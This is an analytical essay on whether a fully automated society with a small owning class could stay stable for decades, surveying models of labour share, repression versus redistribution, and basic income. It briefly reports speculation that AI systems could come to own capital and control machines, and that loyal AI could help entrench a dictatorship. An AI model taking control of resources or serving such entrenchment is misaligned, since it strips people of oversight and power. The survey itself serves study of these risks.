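# Could a society with automated production and a wealthy ruling class stay stable for decades?

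## What the question asks and what it assumes

An automated class society is one in which machines do most of the work and a small group of people owns or controls the machines. It interests economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) because most rulers in history have needed their subjects to grow food, serve in armies and pay taxes, and sufficiently capable machines might end that need. Whether such a society could stay stable for decades is an open question. None has ever existed, so the evidence comes from economic models, past societies that were similar in some respects, and present trends.

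One example is a country of fifty million people in which about fifty thousand households own nearly all the factories, data centres, robots and farmland. It is close to *full automation*, the limiting case in which machines can do every paid task as well as people and at lower cost. The owners and the officials who work with them are the *ruling class*. They hold most productive assets and decide, directly or through the state, how to use force and public money. Control matters much more here than legal title, so if a ministry owned every robot, the few officials who ran it would be the ruling class. Police and soldiers may still be people, or they may be machines that answer to a handful of commanders, and the society's stability depends a good deal on which. Everyone else lives on some mixture of state payments, small shareholdings, charity, and wages from jobs that customers still want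 people to do. The description fits whether these households live in slums or live better than today's middle class.

### What would have to last

"Stable" can refer to a government, a class order or peace between regions, and one of these can fail while another lasts. A government is the particular set of people in office. A *class order* is a lasting division between those who own and rule and those who do not, and it can outlive many governments. If one general deposes another but the same families keep the machines, the class order has survived. A rich automated country could also be calm at home for fifty years while it fought its poorer neighbours. The question here is mainly about the class order, so coups and foreign wars matter because either might bring that order down.

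To stay stable for decades, the ruling order must survive at least one succession, because its founders will have to hand over power within thirty or fifty years.

Instability means that the order ends, or comes close to ending, through violence or disintegration. Rebels might drive out the owners, a faction of the army might seize their assets, a war might wreck the country, or the state might lose the ability to collect taxes and police its territory. But an order can also end peacefully. If parliament gave every citizen an equal share in the machines and the owners complied, the class order would end without the society breaking down, since the courts, the police and the power stations would keep working. People who argue about the "stability" of such a society are often answering different questions, some about whether the class order would last and others about whether the society would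 break down.

*Redistribution*, the transfer of income, services or assets from owners to everyone else, can leave the order in place or end it. A monthly payment leaves it in place as long as the same few people own the machines and can stop the payment, but giving everyone else the machines ends it.

### What ordinary people can withhold

Rulers take account of people who can hurt them. A group's *leverage* is anything it can do or withhold that would hurt its rulers. For most people today, it consists of work, military service, taxes, votes and revolt.

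Full automation would most clearly take away workers' power to strike effectively. A strike now reduces an employer's output for as long as it lasts, and a general strike can stop a country, but an employer that needs no workers would lose no output. Withholding taxes would also lose its force, because governments now raise revenue largely by taxing wages and what people buy with them, and a population that earns almost nothing would have little tax to withhold.

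Soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders or change sides (*defection*). Automation prevents this only if machines take over the guarding, arresting and shooting, and rulers trust them to do it. Full automation in the strict sense includes soldiering, since it is paid work, but an economy could automate warehouse work long before riot policing.

Revolt remains physically possible, but its prospects depend on *repression*, meaning what rulers spend on surveillance, police and arms to prevent or defeat it. People also keep the legal right to vote, though that right may not survive once they have lost their other sources of power. One well-known argument holds that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise, and that they will lose political power when they lose economic power. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published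 in December 2025, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel report this argument but resist its conclusion. They suggest that power can come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction", and that the second may stay widespread when the first does not. Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They would want a legal system that deliberately shares out some milder version of that power.

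An engineered epidemic seems a poor substitute for the strike. Workers can start a strike, scale it, and call it off when they get a deal, but they can do none of this with an epidemic. A commenter under the essay adds that engineered diseases threaten people far more than a state that runs on machines, and that if ordinary people held such a weapon, the state would have strong reason to treat them as a danger and reduce their numbers or their freedom. The commenter also points to a form of leverage missing from the usual list, the need states now have for human minds to run their offices. Automation would erode that leverage too.

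### Why the labour share matters

The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest, the *capital share*, goes to owners of machines, land, firms and other assets. The labour share matters politically because it roughly measures how much income people receive because production needs them, which does not depend on anybody's generosity. It is a poor measure of living standards, since pay can rise while the labour share falls if national income grows fast enough.

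Whether machines raise or lower it depends on how readily firms can swap them for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the textbook production function with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

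where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and c a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative: capital and labour are complements, and piling up machines shrinks the owners' share. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes and the owners' share grows. Take an invented country where capital receives a third of income, and multiply its machines per worker by a hundred. With σ at 0.5 the capital share falls to about half of one per cent. With σ at 2 it rises to 83 per cent.

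Trammell and Patel use this distinction to revisit the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulation has lowered the return on capital and raised wages. The evidence is largely on their side: they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. With full automation the brake fails. Robots stay useful however many there are, because nobody has to operate them, and the owners' share of income rises towards 1. (They use "full automation" a little more loosely than the definition above. People might still work, even at high wages, but production would not need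 them.)

To show what this would do to inequality within a country, they use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. It is the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If a fraction p of the population shares all the income equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini is 1 − p, so a country where a quarter of the people share everything has a Gini of 0.75.

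They put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital paid equally well, the income Gini would rise to match the wealth Gini, which is already higher than any income Gini on record. They expect worse, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot economy. Company shares would gain, and the Gini for those is probably well over 0.9. They suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that the income Gini might settle around 0.95 even if everybody then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Since the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments, it would keep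 rising. The wealth figure is also uncertain, since an earlier version of the essay gave 0.83, from a bank's report that has since gone offline. They also argue that poor countries would lose the chance to catch up by putting cheap labour to work.

### Two objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital's share of income can rise without coming close to 100 per cent. He argues that labour's share falls to zero only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that machines and people are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite), so that people have not even a comparative advantage in any task. The second is that capital accumulates for ever and its income dwarfs labour income. For that to happen, the return on one more machine must stay above the rate at which machines lose value plus the return that savers demand for waiting. Albrecht puts the savers' return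 at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Depreciation is the bigger obstacle, because the same progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. He finds a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible for the newest AI hardware, which would raise the required return to 33 per cent or more at every level of the capital stock. If the actual return ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, possibly with capital taking 70 or 80 per cent of income. He adds that a tax on capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel favour, would fall on workers as long as there are wages, since savers who earn less after tax build fewer machines.

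Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, prove that labor's share of income falls to zero in the long run under the following conditions. Owners can scale up their physical capital proportionally, while each person's skill stays confined to that person. Automation is technically feasible across sectors, and robots can produce the services that make more robots. Savers have some minimum of patience. Finally, people's spending does not shift towards particular kinds of goods as they get very rich. This last condition fails if the rich spend a growing share of their money on human nurses, waiters and musicians.

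So the two sides agree on the direction of the change but not on how far it would go. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the models, finds robustly that fully automating production would lower the labour share, and Albrecht finds a rise in the capital share plausible. Workers' leverage depends heavily on whether capital's share is 80 or 100 per cent. In the textbook function with σ at 2, a general strike in a country where capital takes 80 per cent of income would still wipe out 36 per cent of output, which no ruler could ignore. Workers in a society stuck in Albrecht's halfway position would be weaker than they are today, but that society would not yet be the one in question. A theorem about the long run also cannot show whether the fall in labour's share takes twenty years or two hundred.

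In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he disputes two premises they leave unstated. The first is that people will continue to own the capital and control the machines, whereas he expects AI systems to end up with both. The second is that someone will continue to enforce property claims of any size indefinitely. He doubts that voters with neither economic nor military power would remain the main source of real power. Payments to people without capital or leverage would then be charity, whoever made them. He thinks this charity would be cheap, though, because a very small tax on such a rich economy could keep everyone in comfort.

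I think Mowshowitz's objection limits what the essay can be evidence for.

 

Trammell and Patel derive extreme inequality by assuming that property and government hold steady for generations, which is the point in dispute here. Their essay gives no reason to expect that stability. A commenter under the *Dos Capital* post argues that inequality can undermine it, because people who feel they have no stake in an order stop upholding the property rules that protect the fortunes.

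### The position in late 2026

The best current figures come from the United States, where production still depends on workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in US nonfarm business received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This figure is preliminary. It also follows an annual revision of the national accounts, so it is not directly comparable with the slightly lower figures that newspapers printed for the second quarter.

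Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) traces the decline in US workers' share of GDP from 65 per cent in the early 1950s to 54.1 per cent, as first published, in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the decline came before AI could have played a part. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

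US hiring is weak, but there has been no mass displacement of workers. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that hours worked rose at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while output rose at 3.7 per cent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures of 7.5 million job openings and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September, little changed from the month before. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent that month, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), citing Fortune. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but tighter immigration policy has also slowed labour force growth, so automation cannot be the only cause.

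Ownership has moved much further toward the imagined country. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans held 54 per cent of the public stock that households own, and the next 9 per cent held another 39 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel. The bottom half held 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership is still much less concentrated than in the imagined country, where perhaps one household in four hundred owns nearly everything. The larger difference is that American owners still need workers, who receive more than half of what businesses produce and could stop working.

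## The view that cheap machine force would keep the rulers in place

A ruling class that no longer needed workers might still fear them, because people without jobs can riot, storm a ministry or burn down a data centre. But some writers think an automated class society would last because its rulers could use machines to put down any revolt cheaply, without asking large numbers of people to fight for them.

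The economics blogger Noah Smith (2014) argues in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* that guns made rulers depend on ordinary people. In 1400, the battlefield was ruled by noblemen who had trained all their lives. Once guns arrived, a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman off his horse, and for centuries rulers needed large groups of ordinary people to fight for them. Smith thinks that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support, and that their regimes softened when people saw through them. He expects this dependence to end once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale. A few people could then do what they liked to everyone else, however unpopular they became, and he thinks this could go on forever.

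Quartz also ran the essay, as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Smith rejects the usual answer to mass unemployment, taxing the rich to pay everyone else, because he thinks owners with robot armies would refuse to pay. He points to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments get their money from natural resources and already work hard to prevent rebellion, and asks what they will look like as repression gets cheaper. He ends by imagining owners living with robot servants on walled estates, while robot swarms keep the hungry people outside from farming or mining.

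Smith's history is weaker than his economics. By his own dates, guns began to displace the mounted nobleman about six centuries ago, but democracy has been common for only about two. Kings commanded armies of musketeers for much of the time between. So cheap weapons cannot have been enough to make rulers share power, but they may have been necessary, and Smith's warning depends only on that. It is also hard to explain why the people outside the walls would starve. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling's short reply, *If you are worried about inequality now*, asks why the owners would run huge farms if not to sell food to those people. Owners who needed neither workers nor customers would have little use for most farmland, unless they wanted it for power plants or data centres.

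In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion from the history of states. For most of the five thousand years since the first states, dictatorship was the normal form of government. Democracy has been spreading for only two centuries, and trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece died out after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and vanished in about two. But Garfinkel also mentions Christianity and Islam, whose spread has not reversed in well over a thousand years, and he does not count how many trends reversed and how many lasted. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that democracy is permanent, but it doesn't establish much more.

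Garfinkel puts more weight on a version of the argument that industry brought democracy by changing what the rich had to fear. Industry made them less afraid of voters, since a car factory is harder to break up than a landed estate and an educated workforce was worth some taxes. It also made them more afraid to deny the vote to people in crowded cities and conscript armies. He expects automation to undo both changes. People living on welfare payments would have strong reason to demand the owners' wealth. Transferring it would be simple and disrupt production very little, and owners would gain nothing from a healthier or better-educated population. Owners would therefore have more to lose from democracy and, if machines could suppress protests better than police can, less to fear from ending it. He would bet against democracy in the long run, though he warns that theories of why it spread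 are very hard to confirm.

Even if owners shut the majority out, they might not stay in power, because a dictatorship can be as fragile as a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could help them do so. Every dictator today relies on supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, and who can abandon him. If AI systems carried out his commands instead, he would no longer need those supporters. The systems could also search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters. Human loyalty wavers, but a regime could store and copy the loyalty of its AI systems, much as religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. If this worked, it would help the regime survive the death of its founders, when many regimes are at their weakest.

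MacAskill and Moorhouse present this as one danger among many and put no probability on it. The danger depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, and they say there is no agreed method for building such systems. They also warn that insiders or hackers could steal an automated army, so the rulers could lose power in a new way.

### Revolt as a gamble

These arguments concern what rulers could do with machine force, but not when they would prefer it to buying people off. A hundred millionaires who signed an open letter to the 2025 Davos summit said they had to choose between taxes and pitchforks. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents an economic model in which the rich have a third option, which is to use armed force against a revolt.

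Their society consists of workers, who own no capital, and capitalists, who do no work. Production requires a range of tasks, each of which a machine or a person can do, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker. In an unregulated market, firms hand tasks to machines until a machine and a worker cost the same, so each worker and each unit of capital earns 1. With 10 workers and 5 units of capital, machines do a third of the tasks and total output is 15, of which the workers receive 10 and the owners 5.

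A randomly chosen group of workers then gets the chance to revolt. The revolt succeeds if enough of them join, but nobody knows exactly how many are needed, because each worker has only a rough impression of the regime's strength. A worker who stays at home keeps the wage w. One who joins loses the wage, suffers a further loss c, and gets a reward b only if the revolt succeeds. Joining therefore makes sense only for a worker who expects many others to join.

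Economists call this kind of problem a global game. With perfect information, a revolt by everyone and a revolt by no one could both be stable outcomes. The small errors in people's impressions leave only one. Take the worker whose impression leaves her exactly undecided. She cannot tell whether the others are bolder or more timid than she is, so any turnout from nobody to everybody looks equally likely to her. If a revolt needs a fraction θ of the group, she puts its chance of success at 1 − θ. She is undecided only if (1 − θ) × b equals w + c, the value of what she would give up. That condition fixes the strongest regime that a revolt can bring down. If the regime's true strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then

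probability that the regime survives = (w + c) ÷ b

where b = β × (owners' total income ÷ number of workers).

The constant β measures how strongly a successful revolt attracts workers. If β is 4 and c is zero, then with 10 workers and 5 units of capital, b is 4 × 5/10 = 2, and the regime survives with probability 1/2. If capital doubles to 10 units, b rises to 4 and the probability falls to 1/4. The wage is 1 in both cases, so all the extra danger to the regime comes from the owners' gains.

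The modellers assume this link between inequality and revolt. The reward b is the satisfaction of having taken part in a winning movement, and they let it grow in proportion to the owners' income. For real cases, they cite research connecting England's Swing Riots of 1830 with threshing machines, and a review finding that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. Those people had lost something, so their anger is poor evidence about people whose incomes hold steady while the rich get richer.

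### What the owners would choose

A single firm ignores the danger of revolt because its own machines hardly affect it. The owners together therefore automate more than is good for them. Acemoglu and colleagues next suppose that a state acts for the owners as a group and can hold back automation, redistribute, or repress.

If c is zero and the state's only tool is holding back automation, it would serve the owners best by maximising total wages. The owners' expected income is their income multiplied by their chance of survival, and when c is zero their income cancels out of that product, leaving the total wage bill divided by β. With 10 workers, 10 units of capital and, for simplicity, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, the state would let machines do about 22 per cent of the tasks, while the market would give them half. The owners' income would fall from 10 to 3.7, but their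 chance of survival would rise from 25 to 90 per cent, so their expected income would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. The Roman emperor Vespasian did something similar when he rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but declined to use it, because he wanted to keep the poor fed.

With redistribution, the state taxes all income and spends the money on public services, which a worker loses by joining a revolt. One unit of spending is worth α units of wages to the workers. Once the state has chosen the best tax rate, the owners' expected income is

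(1/β) × (α/2)² ÷ (α − labour share) × output.

Repression uses up a fixed fraction R of output and lowers the chance of a successful revolt to χ. The owners' expected income is then

(1 − χ) × (capital share − R) × output.

In both cases the state also picks the level of automation that suits the owners. The table shows what the owners can expect with 10 workers, α = 3, β = 4 and χ = 5 per cent. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real country.

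| Units of capital | Redistribution | Repression costing 75% of output | Repression costing 40% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| 100 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 58.0 |

When repression takes three quarters of the country's output, redistribution is the better choice for the owners until they have slightly more than 50 units of capital. When it takes 40 per cent, repression is better at every level of capital in the table. Redistribution becomes less attractive because it gets more expensive as machines replace workers, while repression takes the same share of output. As capital rises from 10 units to 100, the best tax rate rises from 37 to 48 per cent, yet the regime's chance of survival under redistribution still falls from 94 to 43 per cent.

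Repression also makes the owners want to automate more, since they no longer have to worry that lower wages will cause a revolt. With 10 units of capital and repression at 40 per cent of output, they would have machines do 89 per cent of the tasks, far more than is efficient. Output would fall from the market level of 20 to about 14, and the wage from 1 to 0.16. The owners would still gain, because their larger share would more than make up for the lower output. The paper's main result is that automation and repression each make the other more attractive to the owners.

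In the long run, the owners can choose redistribution over repression if the threat of revolt is weak enough or repression is expensive enough. The exact condition is that β is at most α ÷ [4(1 − χ)(1 − R)]. But the model also requires β to exceed α/2 in the long run, so (1 − χ)(1 − R) must be below one half. With χ at 5 per cent, repression would have to cost more than 47 per cent of output, which is more than most governments collect in total taxes. If it cost 10 per cent, owners with only 10 units of capital would get 11.0 from repression, compared with 4.6 from redistribution.

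So the conclusion that owners choose force depends a good deal on requiring that β exceed α/2. Acemoglu and colleagues impose this requirement to exclude cases in which redistribution eliminates the risk of revolt. Those cases matter most to anyone who hopes the rich will pay. Suppose that machines do everything and that a 10 per cent tax would eliminate the risk of revolt. The owners would keep 90 per cent of output. Repression that cost 10 per cent and left a 5 per cent chance of overthrow would give them 85.5 per cent on average, so they would rather pay the tax. The choice then depends on whether peace costs less than force, which the model cannot determine because the cost of peace is one of its inputs.

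The paper also favours redistribution by assuming that α is above 2, which means public spending is worth more than twice as much to workers as the same amount in wages. Good hospitals might be worth that much, but with cash α would be 1. In the long run, redistributing cash would bring the owners only a third of what redistribution brings when α is 3.

Governments have often mixed the two policies. In the model, mixing them has no benefit because repression alone sets the risk at χ. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico used force against miners who feared displacement, while the United States found new ways to compensate its coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil used both policies in response to land protests in the 1990s. A real ruling class would probably also combine them, by paying most people and keeping everyone under surveillance.

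### As the machines accumulate

To see what happens over time, Acemoglu and colleagues let the owners save a fixed share of their income and build more machines. If the owners save enough to outpace wear and tear, capital grows without limit and machines eventually do every task. A society with a very weak threat of revolt then stays with redistribution. One with a moderate threat begins with redistribution and switches to repression when capital passes a critical level. One with a strong threat uses repression from the start. Letting firms invent new kinds of work for people does not change the point at which a society switches, at least when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1.

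Owners may choose repression even though it slows economic growth, because faster growth is worth little to them if they expect to lose everything in a revolt. In one of the paper's examples, owners save 40 per cent of their income, capital wears out at 10 per cent per period, and repression costs 65 per cent of output. The owners switch to repression even though the capital stock then ends up growing at 4 per cent per period, while under redistribution its growth rate would approach 10 per cent.

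All these results apply only to histories in which no revolt ever succeeds, which is a severe restriction when the question is whether an order could last for decades. The 5 per cent risk under repression applies to each period. If a period is a year, a regime with that risk has a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. With a 1 per cent risk, the chance is 74 per cent. Survival is far less likely under redistribution in the example, where the chance falls towards 37.5 per cent per period. These figures are not forecasts, since the paper does not say how long a period is and the values of α, β and χ are only illustrative. The theorem shows which policy the owners would choose, but the figures show that it settles little about duration, because how long a repressive order lasts depends on the value assumed for χ.

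The same reasoning leads to a coup when the society starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority, and they vote for the highest tax that the state can collect before owners hide their wealth or move it abroad. The owners can accept this, or they can overthrow the government and pay for repression. In the long run they prefer the coup if the tax rate is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R).

With χ at 5 per cent, this threshold is 43 per cent when repression costs 40 per cent of output, and only 14.5 per cent when it costs 10 per cent. Any democracy with a welfare state would be over the lower figure. The threshold starts higher and falls as capital accumulates, because the owners pay for repression out of their share of output, and that share grows. Repression at 10 per cent of output costs them a fifth of their income if they receive half of all income, but only a tenth if they receive all of it.

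The voters in this model are short-sighted. A majority that saw the coup coming could set the tax just below the threshold, so that the owners would gain nothing by staging one. But the owners would have to trust later parliaments to keep the tax there, and the workers would have to trust the owners not to attempt a coup when repression next became cheaper. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that democracies can handle problems of this kind because their institutions can still commit a society to peaceful redistribution in a world of advanced AI, which makes revolution less likely. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who correctly saw that wealth was concentrating but wrongly expected a crisis because he did not foresee the welfare state.

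Marx's mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who projects a trend forward and assumes that nobody will respond to it, but it is weaker evidence about an automated society. Nineteenth-century factory owners needed their workers, and a coup against the voters would have targeted the people who ran the machines. Goldstein and Salib show how democracy could remain useful to almost everyone, but the coup in the model comes from the few who would do better without it.

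### Where the assumptions could fail

The comparison with redistribution depends on the assumption that repression costs a fixed share of output. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that repression requires an army and security forces that are trained and willing to act. They add that AI may lower the cost, which would strengthen their conclusion. The cost might also fall as a share of output because the economy grows. In the example, output rises roughly fivefold as capital grows from 10 to 100 units, but the number of workers stays the same, and it is not obvious why watching them should cost five times as much.

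Rebels can use cheap machines too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that building and operating a swarm of drones currently costs much less than defending against one. Smith expects cheap drones to protect the few from the many, but a few famous owners with large houses would also make good targets. The price of drones alone is not enough to tell which side they would help more. Evidence about how armed forces already use machines, and how many people they still need to run them, would be more useful.

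A second difficulty is that the owners in the model act as one. Acemoglu and colleagues begin with firms that automate too much because each ignores the danger to all, then add a state that solves this problem. They do not explain how owners who could not agree to automate less would agree on who pays for the police or who commands them. Kling thinks owners of drone armies are unlikely to simply repress everyone else, and expects that, at the least, some would fight one another. Past coups and splits within ruling groups are the obvious evidence here.

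The model also assumes that the security forces have no aims of their own. The state pays R and gets obedience. But as long as police and soldiers are people, they have families among the workers, and they can see what happens to wages when repression lets the owners automate further. They can defect, or demand a larger share for staying loyal. The history of how armies responded to orders to fire on crowds therefore bears directly on χ. MacAskill and Moorhouse's obedient machines would make the assumption much more realistic, so the model fits a society that has already automated its police better than one that is still trying to. The dangerous period comes before that, when the owners have automated most people's work but still depend on some of those people for protection.

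Finally, the model leaves out other countries, apart from a passing mention of capital that owners might hide abroad. Foreign governments could arm the rebels or the rulers, and people could leave. Judging whether poor regions could seriously harm rich ones would require evidence about weapons, trade and migration. If a neighbouring country redistributed and avoided revolt, then at the growth rates in the paper's example its capital would grow more than three times as much over twenty periods as the repressive country's. The repressive owners might then be too weak to defend themselves against that neighbour, even if they were safe from their own people.

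## The view that the rich could afford to keep everyone comfortable

Some writers think an automated society would become so rich that its owners could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny part of their income. Comfortable people would have little reason to rebel, so a very unequal society could last with hardly any force. Even owners who could put down any revolt might prefer to prevent one this way.

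The blogger Rudolf Laine described such a society in an essay that Scott Alexander discusses in his Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Laine expects machines to take over all work, including founding companies. Everyone would have equally good AI advice on investing and earn the same return, so fortunes would keep their relative sizes forever. At best, he writes, this would be like "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but any importance people had would come from something they or a relative did before the machines came.

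Laine considers the rich keeping everyone comfortable the best case, but still finds it somewhat horrifying. Like Garfinkel, he thinks governments would have less reason to share once they no longer needed an educated workforce. Alexander is less worried. He suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor live like kings, though he mentions a strong objection.

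### What one per cent would buy

World output is roughly 180 trillion dollars a year, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, the unit the World Bank uses to measure poverty. Divided among about 8.3 billion people, that is 60 dollars a day each. If output grew tenfold and 1 per cent of it were shared equally, everyone would get about 6 dollars a day, a tenth of today's average.

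The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than 3 dollars a day, so this payment would be more than enough to end extreme poverty. But it is below 8.30 dollars a day, the Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Someone in either country who had lost a wage would hardly be comfortable on it.

More generally, the payment is

share given away × growth in output × 60 dollars a day.

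If the economy grew tenfold, owners would have to give up 10 per cent of output to provide everyone with today's world average income. If it grew a hundredfold, they would have to give up 1 per cent. At 10 per cent growth a year, output takes 24 years to grow tenfold and 48 years to grow a hundredfold. At 3 per cent, it takes 78 years to grow tenfold. Alexander is thinking of a civilisation that settles other stars, where a tiny share might well be enough, but it would not be enough in the first decades after people lost their wages.

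A tenth of output is still not an outlandish amount, since rich countries already spend about a fifth of theirs on pensions, health care and benefits, although they raise much of the money from people who work. A rich country that shared only with its own citizens could also pay them more. If its output per person rose from 80,000 dollars a year to 800,000, 1 per cent of output would give each citizen about 22 dollars a day, but people in poorer countries would get nothing.

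These sums assume that a dollar will keep buying the same things. Machines would probably make clothes and medical advice very cheap, but they can't make more land. Alexander expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to rise sharply in value. Suppose someone receives 60 dollars a day and spends 10 of it on rent for the land under their home. If land rents rise tenfold along with output, the land alone will cost 100 dollars a day.

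*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of proposals for sharing the gains from AI, notes that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share has been fairly flat. This is less reassuring than it looks, because even at a constant share, resource rents would grow tenfold if the economy did. The paper also considers a future in which AI systems run their own economy alongside the human one and compete with people for energy, land and minerals. Population also matters, because twice as many people would each receive half as much.

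Owners who wanted to keep people comfortable would probably have to provide housing and power, or tax land and share the proceeds. An advantage of a land tax is that nobody can avoid it by moving land abroad.

### Why owners might pay

The obvious reason for the owners to provide for everyone else is fear of revolt. In the provision argument, people want a certain standard of living and will leave the owners alone once they have it, so the cost of keeping the peace falls from 10 per cent of output to 1 per cent as the economy grows from ten times its present size to a hundred times. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, however, revolt becomes more attractive as the owners get richer. Which is right depends on whether people judge their lives by what they have or by what the owners have.

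Owners might also pay out of generosity. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander tells well-off readers to stop worrying about a permanent underclass, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. Alexander jokes that the worst they can expect is a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His underlying argument is that when a few people own almost everything, one generous owner could support everybody else. But if that owner had 1 per cent of the world's capital and gave away a tenth of it, the gift would bring in about 0.1 per cent of world output. The economy would have to grow a thousandfold before that gave everyone today's average income. We also can't infer much from one man's pledge about what his heirs would do.

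Existing law might keep payments going too. Owners rely on courts to protect their shares, and the same courts enforce pensions and benefits, so owners who want property law to survive have some reason to leave the rest of the law in place. However, a parliament can legally abolish a benefit without touching anyone's shares, so the law delays owners more than it stops them. The law may not protect the owners either, since *On Owning Galaxies* and thezvi both dispute the assumption that today's property rights would survive the arrival of very advanced AI.

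### Whether owners need customers

People often say that the rich would have to pay everyone else because somebody must buy what the robots make. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea with an economic model in which the owners hold all the political power.

People in the model buy goods in order of need. They buy one unit of the most basic good, then one of the next, until their money runs out. Each good has an owner with a modern way of making it that uses less ordinary labour than the old way. AI has replaced the skilled staff who used to run the modern factories, and competition from the old method keeps prices where they were. The government taxes profits at a rate τ and shares the money equally as a basic income. Each person can then afford this many goods:

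l ÷ [cO × (1 − τ) + cN × τ]

where l is what a person earns from ordinary labour, cO is the cost of making a good the old way, and cN is the cost of making it the modern way.

Suppose l is 10, cO is 1 and cN is 0.5. With no tax, everyone buys ten goods. The owner of good 3, say soap, already sells to the whole population and wants no tax. The owner of good 12, say holiday flights, has no customers. She would choose a tax of one third, which lets people afford exactly twelve goods, because a lower rate would leave her without customers and a higher one would reduce her profit. If a single owner decides policy, the basic income is therefore just large enough for people to buy that owner's product. If the state cannot collect that much tax, the owner would rather block AI and keep the salaried middle class as customers.

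Saint-Paul then lets the owners bid against each other. Each offers the government money for a preferred policy, and the government chooses the policy with the highest total offer. The basic income falls to zero because it reduces the owners' combined profit. In the example, the owners make a profit of 5 from each person without a tax. The one-third tax takes 2 from them and gives it to their customers, who spend it on two more goods. The two goods together cost 1 to make, so the owners recover only half of what they gave away and end up with 4. The makers of luxuries gain, but the makers of necessities lose more and can outbid them.

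In the model, certain owners therefore have a reason to pay for redistribution, but owners as a group do better without it. The model also fits full automation poorly, because people in it still earn wages from ordinary labour. If l is zero, the formula gives zero goods at any tax rate, because the government can tax only the profits from sales to people with wages.

Saint-Paul also assumes that the owners are so few that their demand for any one product is negligible. That is reasonable for soap but not for copper or electricity. A mine can sell copper to a robot maker, which sells robots to a data centre, which sells computing to the mine. If the owners consume a tenth of output and invest the rest in new machines, they can buy everything produced without any outside customers. Growiec and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI systems put their income into more computers and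 robots. They warn that a tax on consumption might then fail because too little of the output would go to human consumption.

So owners could get by trading only with one another, at least after they had moved their capital into producing things that other owners want. A supermarket chain can't quickly become a copper mine, and its owners would lose a lot of money if their customers stopped earning. They would have good reason to support a basic income while wages were collapsing. That might help people through the transition, but it is a poor reason to expect payments to continue for decades.

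### Cash, services and shares

Each of these motives could weaken, so it matters how easily the owners could stop paying. A promise is hard to believe when the person making it will later have the power and motive to break it, which economists call a commitment problem.

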